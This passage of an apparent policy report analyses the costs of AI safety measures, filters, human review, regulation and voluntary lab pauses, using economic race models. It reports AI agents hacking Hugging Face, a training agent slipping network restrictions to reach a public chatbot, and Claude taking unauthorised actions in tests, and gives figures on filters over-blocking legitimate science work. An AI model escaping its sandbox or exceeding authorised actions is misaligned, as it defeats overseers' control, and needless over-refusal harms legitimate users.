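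Young defines the tax rate as the square of cos α, which removes the sign of the cosine. The rate is therefore 25% at both 60° and 120°, even though by the formula a shift towards safety raises the mathematics score at 60° and lowers it at 120°. Young describes very small angles as the hardest case, in which gains in safety reduce capability almost one for one, yet by the formula a capability declines only if the angle exceeds 90°. The method of Sun and colleagues follows the same logic, because it corrects the safety adjustment only when the angle between the two adjustments is greater than 90°.

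The theory also divides the tax into a part that shrinks as models get larger and a part that remains. A small model represents many unrelated features in few dimensions, so some overlap by accident. On average this adds m/d to the tax rate, where m is the number of unrelated capabilities and d is the number of dimensions. With 40 such capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, the addition is 1%, and doubling the dimensions halves it. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves. Persuasive writing and manipulation both require a sense of what the reader believes, and a useful compound and a poison may depend on the same chemistry. Young expects these overlaps to remain however large the model gets.

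Developers could check this by measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes, to see where it shrinks and where it levels off. Young leaves that experiment to future work. The theory also covers only small changes to a model and only its average behaviour, and Young thinks the tax is probably higher for safety that has to withstand deliberate attack.

### Filters, refusals and weaker substitutes

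Developers also add filters, separate AI systems that check requests and answers. These leave the model's abilities intact, but they use more computing, add waiting time and block some requests. The AI developer Anthropic found that its first "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, cut the success rate of attempts to get round its model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also reported that the filters needed 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of real requests, an increase too small to be statistically significant.

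Later work has removed most of the extra computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a stronger filter that needed about 50% more computation than the original system. They then put a lighter filter in front of it, which checked every exchange and passed on about 10%. If the lighter check takes one unit of computation and the thorough one takes three, 100 exchanges take 100 + 30 = 130 units instead of 300. The lighter check accounts for 77% of that total because it runs on every exchange, so they replaced it with a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while answering, which adds almost no computation. The final system needed a fortieth of the stronger filter's computation, or about 1% extra computing, and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The filters read an answer in batches as the model writes it, so users don't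 have to wait for a check of the finished text.

Those figures are for filters on a narrow range of subjects, mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic blocked far more in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, because of the model's abilities in hacking and biology. When the filters flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. According to the model's system card, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, so customers in that field got little from the newer model.

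Independent testers found the same unevenness. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% when the weaker model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut the score from 93.2% to 55.6% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. In a test of long tasks for AI agents, the filters affected about 35% of tasks. The scores that count refusals as failures matter to customers who reach the model through their own software, because they get a plain refusal unless they switch on the weaker model.

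Some drawbacks of safeguards do not show up in scores. Anthropic keeps all requests to Fable 5 for 30 days to study misuse, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have meant handing over secret questions. On the later Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also checks files and search results that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch to a weaker model.

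Anthropic accepted many of the mistaken blocks on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters include a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A stricter filter added that June flagged more routine programming work. In biology, Anthropic chose to block almost everything rather than hold the model back for weeks or months while staff refined the filter, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Developing the safeguards also took more staff, and the company doubled the number working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. By August it was sending about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, though it still sent professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design there.

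### Whether losing a dangerous ability is a cost

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of training so that the model learns the related skills less well. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. As a hypothetical example, a model trained this way might score ten points lower on a hacking test.

Most customers never ask a model to break into a computer, so they lose nothing if it gets worse at hacking. The public gains if criminals get less help. The developer loses only what customers would have paid for the missing skill, mainly security firms that use it to find flaws in their clients' systems before criminals do. The ten-point drop is therefore a poor measure of c. A better measure would be lost sales plus any decline in ordinary programming ability, which overlaps with hacking.

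Filters have the advantage that a developer can lift them for customers it trusts, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 to selected security organisations, whereas material left out of training is missing for everyone. But some developers, such as the Chinese company Moonshot with its Kimi models, publish their models' weights (parameters) and can't make people who run the models on their own machines keep the filters. Making these models worse at hacking may be the only lasting protection. The Decoder quotes a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that the hacking abilities of such open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

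The two methods can also partly replace each other. Opus 5's cybersecurity filters send requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5's do, presumably because a less dangerous model needs less filtering.

### Confining the cost to risky tasks

Some advocates of expensive safety measures argue that developers don't need to apply them everywhere. If 1% of tasks are dangerous and handling them safely makes them ten times as expensive, 100 tasks that used to cost 100 units now cost 99 + 10 = 109, an increase of 9%. Even a hundredfold cost adds only about 10% if it applies to one task in a thousand. Companies already do something similar when they let a few trusted employees use the bank account and have everyone else send in requests. Leike makes a related point about using AI for alignment research. If that research would take 1% of a new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% raises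 that to only 11%.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on sorting tasks accurately and with little computing. The first filter in Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system passed on about 10% of traffic, nearly all of it harmless. If a developer used ten times as much computing on that 10%, total computing would rise by 90%. The share of dangerous tasks also has to be measured by the computing they use, because they may be longer than other tasks. If they are 1% of tasks but use 10% of the computing, the increase is again 90%.

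The average drop in performance is also a poor guide to who will want to evade a safeguard. Fable 5's filters barely changed its overall score with Vals AI, but they cut its score on the science questions by more than a third. A marketing agency would hardly notice such a safeguard, while a biotechnology firm could lose most of what it is paying for. Each customer weighs its own c against the expected loss from evading, so when the drop in performance is concentrated in a few tasks, the customers who depend on those tasks have the most reason to evade. Some of them are legitimate experts, and giving verified professionals access reduces their reason to lie about their identity or purpose.

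### A tax that may rise and then fall

The tax may also change as AI becomes more capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, treats the necessary spending on safety as depending on total spending on capability. Some safety problems have a lasting solution, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings, so the tax shrinks once somebody finds it. Others, such as computer security, need new work with every advance. Many technologies have both kinds of problem, and the tax peaks before falling to a lower, permanent level. In a hypothetical example, developers who have spent $10 billion on capability need $500 million of safety work, a tax of 5%. At $100 billion they might need $30 billion, or 30%, and at $1 trillion only $40 billion, or 4%.

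Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when AI is mildly to moderately more intelligent than people. Earlier systems have fewer ways to cause a global catastrophe, and by the time much stronger ones arrive, researchers will have practiced controlling weaker ones. In between, AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this forecast.

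Current measurements cannot settle whether the cost of safety peaks and then falls as models become more capable. Sun and colleagues found no clear trend between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, but all of their models were far below the capability level at which Cotton-Barratt expects the peak. The burden of Claude's biology filters rose and fell in a similar way on a smaller scale. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of biology questions, but when Fable 5 became capable enough to help with dangerous research, the company blocked nearly the whole subject. Two months later, it had improved the filters and removed most of the unnecessary blocking, although professional biologists still bore much of the burden.

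If the compliance penalty does peak, a sanction that was large enough in earlier years may be too small when the danger is greatest. In the earlier example, complying would cost the company 5% of revenue, hiding a breach would cost 1%, and the chance of punishment was 20%, so the break-even sanction was 20% of a year's revenue. If the cost of complying rose to 30% and nothing else changed, the break-even sanction would rise to 145%.

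## What human review, legal compliance and pauses cost

Christiano's point that human review weighs more as AI gets cheaper also applies as AI gets faster, because people read at much the same speed from one year to the next. Suppose an AI agent writes a piece of software in an hour and a person needs ten minutes to check it. If the agent waits for each check, a piece takes 70 minutes instead of 60, so the agent finishes 14% fewer pieces than it would without review. When the AI takes time a and the reviewer takes time r, the share of output lost is

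c = r / (a + r),

which approaches 100% as a shrinks.

The agent could instead start on the next piece while the reviewer reads the last one. The firm would then lose no output, but it would have to pay r/a reviewers for every agent. The firm could also check only a sample. If its AI becomes ten times as fast and it hires no more reviewers, it can check a tenth of the work.

| Time the AI takes (review takes 10 minutes) | Output lost if the AI waits | Reviewers needed per agent if it doesn't wait | Share of work the original staff can check |
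|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14% | 0.17 | 100% |
| 6 minutes | 63% | 1.7 | 10% |
| 36 seconds | 94% | 17 | 1% |

### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limit and measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before they go into the product. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Some of that rise reflected company-wide trends. When developers were compared only with colleagues in the same month, AI accounted for a rise of about 46%.

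The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI check the code. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. To keep commenting on 39% of all changes, reviewers would have had to comment on nearly twice as many as they did.

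AI-written code took about 20% longer than other code to go from its first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for the size of the change.

The software did not visibly get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects that surface slowly and code that is hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught the problems that people used to catch, or the damage may take longer to appear.

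The company broke no law, because nobody required it to have people review its code. A firm legally required to have a person study every change would have had to hire many more reviewers, slow its developers down, or pretend that the changes had been studied.

### Whether a reviewer improves the result

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Pairs also did worse at making decisions than at creating something new, and a reviewer who approves an AI's action is making a decision.

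Human review can make decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI decides 95 cases in 100 correctly, and a reviewer corrects half of the five mistakes but wrongly overrules a tenth of the 95 correct decisions. Together they get 95 − 9.5 + 2.5 = 88 right, seven fewer than the AI alone, so c includes both the reviewer's wages and the lost accuracy.

This argument is weaker for review meant to prevent disasters. If each wrong refusal causes an hour's delay, but the mistakes the reviewer catches would have emptied a bank account, the firm may be better off with review even though the pair is right less often.

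Human and AI reviewers also notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess the criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers in the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI and 20.9% for two AIs. Of the points that only the AIs raised, 82% were correct. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but made only 46% of the panel's specific criticisms. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a person who reads the paper would.

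### Approval without reading

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways of checking whether a firm meets this duty.

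An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and warned about relying too much on the system, and that there is a stop button. This is quick, but a firm can satisfy every item while its overseers approve everything unread. Alternatively, researchers could observe overseers at work and count how many faulty outputs they catch. That measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, the results may not apply to other workplaces, and nobody knows how often to repeat the test as staff and software change. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

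It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether a reviewer is checking carefully. Suppose the AI in the invoice business makes a mistake in one payment out of 1,000. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, and an inspector who opens 100 files at random has a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. An inspector who plants 20 false invoices learns much more, because a careful reviewer might catch 15 of them, while one who approves everything catches none.

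Approval without reading becomes evasion once managers know about it, because the signature then hides the breach. Such approval often starts without anyone deciding on it. A reviewer whose workload has doubled, and who has found nothing wrong for months, reads a little faster each week. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no faults, but they look the same in the log as approvals given without reading.

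This kind of evasion is hard to deter with financial penalties. The evader's handicap, e, is a few seconds of clicking, and the detection probability, p, is low unless inspectors test the reviewers themselves, so deterrence depends almost entirely on the size of the sanction, F.

Automated monitoring avoids the mismatch in speed, because the computing it needs grows in proportion to the work it checks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system for the company's own research. Simple detectors check every word or part of a word that a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI put the overhead at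 roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, far more than the 1% or so for the best filters on customers' requests. If the model worked ten times as fast, the overhead would still be about 20%, whereas that of human review in the earlier example would rise from 14% to 63%. The people who answer the alerts could still become a bottleneck, since ten times as much activity would produce ten times as many alerts unless the detectors improved.

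### The 17% estimate for the AI Act

Laws on AI also require documents, tests and records, and the figure most often quoted for their cost is 17%. Marino and Lane (2026), for example, write in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total expense. The number comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered before proposing the law. Researchers at the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, listed the tasks that the planned rules would create and estimated how much working time each would take. The rules covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The researchers separately calculated the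 cost of having a system formally assessed.

Critics soon applied the figure to the whole economy. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller presented a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted lighter rules. Newspapers repeated the €31 billion estimate.

The think tank CEPS objected to this use of its work. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explained that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of all AI systems (the Commission expected 5–15%). If those systems also account for 10% of spending, the average cost across all AI is at most 1.7%. The full 17% applies only to a firm that builds a high-risk system and previously did nothing the law requires. A firm that already tests its software for accuracy and keeps good records would pay less, perhaps 8.5% if it did half of the required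 work.

So 17% is an upper bound for one kind of firm, under the assumptions of a 2021 forecast about a draft law. It is still a heavy burden. If a firm has a 10% profit margin and the high-risk system makes up half of its costs, adding 17% to that half would use up about three-quarters of its profit.

### Costs that weigh most on small firms

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. CEPS estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Mueller warned that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS thought this figure came from adding the top setup estimate of €330,000 to one year's maintenance of €71,400.

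The two sides disagreed largely about how many firms would have to build a quality management system from scratch. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller included the cost of such a system, while Commission staff called this misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. The staff's claim is plausible for a medical device maker but less so for a start-up that sells software for sorting job applications.

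A fixed cost produces a larger c for a small firm than for a large one. At the top of CEPS's range, a quality management system costs €687,000 over five years, or about €137,000 a year. That is 14% of revenue for a firm that earns €1 million a year, 1.4% at €10 million and 0.14% at €100 million. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, gives higher figures for a company with 50 workers, with €320,000–600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year after that.

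Later critics have added few measurements. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) refers to significant compliance costs for American companies but doesn't estimate them. *What's up with AI and the EU Digital Framework?*, by the law firm Ashurst, summarises a study published by the European Parliament, which found that overlaps between the AI Act and other digital laws delay products and burden small firms most. A delay of several months could cost a start-up more than the paperwork does, and the 17% figure doesn't include the cost of delay.

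*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used language models to estimate what AB 1018 would cost firms. The bill would regulate automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to read it, estimate the hours of work it would cause and choose suitable wage rates. Most estimates were between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, but the highest, $8.3 million, was more than 13 times the lowest. The wage rates also differed, with Gemini using $150–250 an hour and Grok about $70.

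Rinehart then used the models to guess which industries the bill would cover, and estimated a total cost to the economy of anywhere from billions to low trillions of dollars. He acknowledged that these totals were sure to be too high. In an earlier exercise, he found that language models usually came close to existing estimates for a law's first year but predicted much higher costs for later years. Guesses like these can show which duties might take the most time, but they are weak evidence for the size of c.

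The same method gave a far smaller burden for New York's RAISE Act, which is mainly a disclosure law. The models' estimates of a developer's first-year compliance work ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. The burden therefore depends more on what AI laws require than on how many there are, since testing, documenting and supervising a high-risk product can take a sizeable share of a small firm's budget.

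### Letting AI do the compliance work

AI is already making some of this work faster. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that the AI tool AutoIND cut the time needed to draft applications to test new drugs by about 97%. People still had to correct and complete the drafts. If drafting and checking had each taken 100 hours, and checking time stayed the same, the total would fall from 200 hours to about 103, of which 100 would be human review.

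Marino and Lane argue that firms will have to automate compliance checks, because AI systems change so often that a manual assessment is out of date before it is finished. They propose software with an "inspector" that continuously checks a system against the law and a "mechanic" that repairs whatever fails, for instance by removing faulty training data. The inspector then checks the system again. The inspector is only as reliable as the information it receives, and the problem of verifying information from outside suppliers is still unsolved.

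Automation can also help evaders, because the tools that write an honest firm's test reports can write false ones just as easily. So e falls along with c. Whether evasion becomes more attractive depends on which falls further, and on whether regulators can check the reports against the system itself.

Some costs will be hard to reduce through automation. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the examples of guarding a data centre, tests that inherently require human testers, and waiting periods. If a law made developers wait six months before distributing a new model's weights, software could not shorten the wait.

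For duties that software can take over, Cullen O'Keefe and Frazier propose in the same paper that a law should take effect only once compliance is cheap. They call this an "automatability trigger". (The two place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over how strictly to regulate AI.) Their illustration is a law against exporting the weights of models that would greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Today, finding out whether a model does so takes experts a lot of work, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would start to apply one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed that

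- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones,
- is available to every affected firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model, and
- produces a summary that people can easily check.

The example covers only models that took more than $10 million of computing to train, so the test would add at most 0.1% to that expense. Existing laws often use size thresholds so that only rich companies bear the cost of compliance, whereas the trigger would limit the cost for every company.

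Even a test this accurate would leave work for human reviewers. If ten models in 1,000 were dangerous, it would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about ten more, so about half of the firms stopped would have a harmless model and a reason to appeal.

The main objection is that a model that can help build a pathogen may arrive before a cheap test for it does, so the law would not apply when people most needed it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this, and say the choice depends on whether a legislature is more afraid of regulating too early or too late. They also admit that it would be hard to measure how much money the software saves. A trigger might at least speed up the software's arrival, since developers would know there would be a market for it.

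### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading American developers chose to pause some of their work. Because the pauses were voluntary, this report counts the lost time as a safety tax, not a compliance penalty, but the developers' experience gives some idea of how much time they would lose in a compulsory pause.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped research in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and resumed it piece by piece. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

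A second halt followed on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It also abandoned training the model involved. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that teams of AI agents then attacked the company's research systems to look for weaknesses, using hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words). Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

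The second halt lasted 11 days, or 3% of a year. Adding the two weeks in the summer brings the total to 25 days, or about 7%. This figure probably overstates lost progress in one respect, because staff kept working and some of the idle computers could run security tests. But it leaves out the abandoned model, the postponed run and the lasting effect of stricter rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires a safety case (a documented argument that a step is safe) and that its new requirements slow releases.

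Anthropic also paused parts of its work after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests, and had resumed most of it by September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, until January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would use the time to work on security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue.

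Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate may be so small because the delay holds up only one stage of one model's development. Researchers keep looking for better methods in the meantime and can use what they find in the later run. Suppose, with invented figures, that large pretraining runs account for a quarter of the company's progress. The company would then lose about ten days of progress in six weeks without one. If the staff and computers freed for other research make up three-quarters of that loss, the net delay is about two and a half days.

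The same reasoning suggests that a narrow pause sets a developer back by much less than the pause's length, and that a pause on all research would set it back far more. A pause of the same length would also lose more progress over time. If AI doubled the speed of research, a complete six-week standstill would lose as much progress as twelve weeks of research used to produce. For the public, the date a dangerous capability first appears also depends on other developers. If a rival was going to reach it first, Anthropic's delay does not postpone that date, although the extra security work may still make Anthropic's own model safer.

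## How competition magnifies a small handicap

A developer that pauses alone loses time and may also fall behind its rivals. The earlier examples included only what an evader saves by not complying. When the first or best product takes most of the sales, an evader also wins customers it would otherwise have lost, and those customers may be worth many times what it saves.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of competing AI developers. In it, three developers that are level each have a one-in-three chance of winning the market, while a developer a year ahead of the other two has a 55% chance. The leader may still lose because customers can switch to an AI model that arrives later. If the market is worth $10 billion in future profit, a year's lead is worth about $2.2 billion on average, even if the developer gained it by breaking a rule that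 would have cost only a few million dollars to follow.

If a rule delays all three developers by a year, each still has a one-in-three chance. They earn their profits later and pay the direct cost of complying, but none falls behind the others. A firm that would never adopt an expensive precaution alone may therefore accept a law that imposes it on the whole industry.

Developers are still tempted to evade the common rule, though. A developer that secretly ignores it while the other two obey gets the year's lead and the 55% chance. If all three ignore it, they are level again, but their AI models are less safe. In the same economic model, a catastrophe caused by one developer destroys the prize for all of them, so a careful developer bears the handicap of its caution alone but shares the benefit with its rivals.

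### How a lag grows

Suppose one developer's AI doubles in ability every 3.6 months, and a rule slows a rival's progress by 10%, so that the rival's AI doubles every 4 months. After a year, the first developer's AI is 10 times as capable as at the start, and the rival's is 8 times as capable. The first developer reached that level after 10.8 months, so the rival is 1.2 months behind.

| Time since the rule began | Growth without the rule | Growth with a 10% slowdown | Lag | Slower AI's ability as a share of the faster one's |
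|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 8-fold | 1.2 months | 79% |
| 2 years | 102-fold | 64-fold | 2.4 months | 63% |
| 3 years | 1,024-fold | 512-fold | 3.6 months | 50% |

The lag in months depends only on the slowdown and the time elapsed, but the gap in ability also depends on how fast the field improves. If ability doubled once a year, the rival would still be 1.2 months behind after the first year, but its AI would be only 7% less capable instead of 21%.

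A safety measure that makes each finished model 10% less capable, without slowing research, does far less damage than a 10% slowdown in research. It puts the developer about half a month behind, and the lag never grows. Developers are therefore more tempted to break a rule that slows research than one that makes the finished product worse by the same percentage.

The table may understate the lag if developers use their own AI for research, because the slower developer then also has weaker tools. It may overstate the lag if the slower developer can copy published methods or hire the leader's staff.

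### When a few weeks matter

In the model with three developers, a lead of 1.2 months would raise the chance of winning from 33.3% to only about 35.4%, if the same curve holds for short leads. But in a $10 billion market, two percentage points are worth $200 million. The company in the earlier sanction example had a net saving from evasion of $40 million and a 20% chance of punishment, so its break-even sanction was $200 million. If evading also gave it this lead, its gain would rise to $240 million and its break-even sanction to $1.2 billion. If the slightest lead were certain to win the whole market, the break-even sanction would exceed $33 billion.

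The value of a short lead depends heavily on the market. A lead is valuable when buyers make lasting choices during it, for instance when a hospital group signs a five-year contract or a software firm builds its product around one developer's model. It is worth little when customers can switch quickly, or when last month's model already does everything they need.

*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that a few companies are likely to dominate because training is expensive, good data is becoming scarce and skilled researchers are hard to hire. It argues that the hope of capturing such a market gives developers an incentive to test too little and under-report risks. But high costs can keep newcomers out without making a brief lead among the existing companies decisive.

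Later evidence suggests that the market is becoming less concentrated. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that a growing number of developers have models near the top of public rankings, and that use is spreading across developers, each of which keeps its own relative strengths. With so many developers near the top, a lag of 1.2 months could move one down several places in the rankings, but it may not lose many customers as a result.

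### A race in which the fastest takes everything

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models the extreme case. Two developers race through a fixed number of steps towards a large prize, earning a small income on the way. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless one skips them and moves at a higher speed, s, but runs a risk, R, of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. A third type starts carefully and then copies whatever its rival did last. Over time, developers imitate the types that earn most.

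Suppose the prize is close and much larger than the income along the way. Two careful developers can each expect half of it. Two careless ones can also expect half each, and they finish s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − R. Both are therefore better off being careful when s(1 − R) < 1, or

R > 1 − 1/s.

This is not enough to make them careful, because a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If a rival is equally likely to be either type, a careful developer gets half the prize or nothing, which averages a quarter. A careless one gets all or half, which averages three quarters, and gets it s times as fast. Careful behaviour therefore spreads only when 3s(1 − R) < 1, or

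R > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between these two values of R, all developers would do better if everyone were careful, but careless developers take over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. At s = 1.5, it covers risks from 33% to 78%. The formulas also give the zone for smaller handicaps.

| How much slower the careful developer is | Risk above which both would gain from being careful | Risk above which they become careful |
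|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% |
| 33% (s = 1.5) | 33% | 78% |
| 50% (s = 2) | 50% | 83% |

Reducing the slowdown from safety measures barely helps in this race. Cutting it from 33% to 1% lowers the risk needed to keep developers careful only from 78% to 67%, and it widens the dilemma zone. If the prize goes to whoever finishes first by any margin, a developer slowed by 1% still loses, just like one slowed by 33%.

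The assumption that the winner takes all is also the model's weakest. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that existing models rely heavily on winner-takes-all races, and that AI development need not follow this pattern where institutions favour cooperation. It mentions shared safety tests and the proposed Windfall Clause, under which developers would share extraordinary profits more widely. If the winner had to give away half the prize, a lead would be worth half as much.

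With more than two competitors, the dilemma zone grows because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is careless and wins. The usual punishment, in which a careless developer that is caught loses its income for that step, fails when the prize is near because that income is trivial beside the prize. The results stayed the same when Han and colleagues also took away the developer's income for all later steps. A fine based on this year's turnover has the same weakness.

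When the prize is distant, current income matters more and careful developers usually do better. Monitoring then has a strong effect, and can even be excessive, because it may discourage risks that would have been worth taking. (Han and colleagues judge this by the developers' own average earnings. Counting harm to the public would justify more caution.)

### Slowing down the developers that regulators catch

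*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) added regulators and a punishment that lowers a company's chance of winning the prize. Governments license private regulators, which either invest in good detection tools or save the money and detect nothing. AI companies see which kind they face before deciding how careful to be. If the regulator catches a company being careless, the company has to slow down. In the main version, it slows to half the speed of a careful company, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of beating a careful rival.

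With that punishment, a detection rate of about 60% worked best. At lower rates, companies took too many risks unless the punishment was harsher, while higher rates also deterred risks that society would have preferred companies to take. Bova and colleagues doubt that governments could simply ban a powerful company that broke the rules, and point out that Microsoft kept operating in its markets after its competition cases.

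How governments pay the regulators also matters. If a regulator earns a bounty for each breach it discovers, a good one scares companies into behaving and then has no breaches left to find. It stops investing in detection, and the companies become careless again. Bova and colleagues found that it worked better to pay regulators steadily and take the money back if they missed a breach they should have found. But the government has to learn about the missed breaches from somewhere else, so it still needs its own inspectors. Nobody yet knows whether real regulators could detect 60% of breaches.

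*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment on how people behave in such races, in which 338 people played in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

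The researchers had predicted that players facing 90% would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general attitude to risk made no significant difference either. The other player did seem to matter. When two players were level, one who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to an unsafe choice if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses.

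Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these comparisons in advance, and companies may behave differently from online players with little at stake. But if companies react the same way, evasion could spread through an industry just because firms believe their rivals are evading. Inspections would then also be useful for reassuring honest firms that their rivals are honest.

### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

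In Han's model a developer is either careful or careless. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer chooses how much computing to buy for performance and how much for safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets a fixed prize unless a disaster occurs, in which case nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

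Leaving out constants, performance P and safety S are

P = x^β and S = y^α / P^θ,

where x is the computing spent on performance and y the computing spent on safety. S measures the odds against a disaster, so S = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β describe how quickly more computing improves safety and performance. The most important quantity is θ, which describes how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

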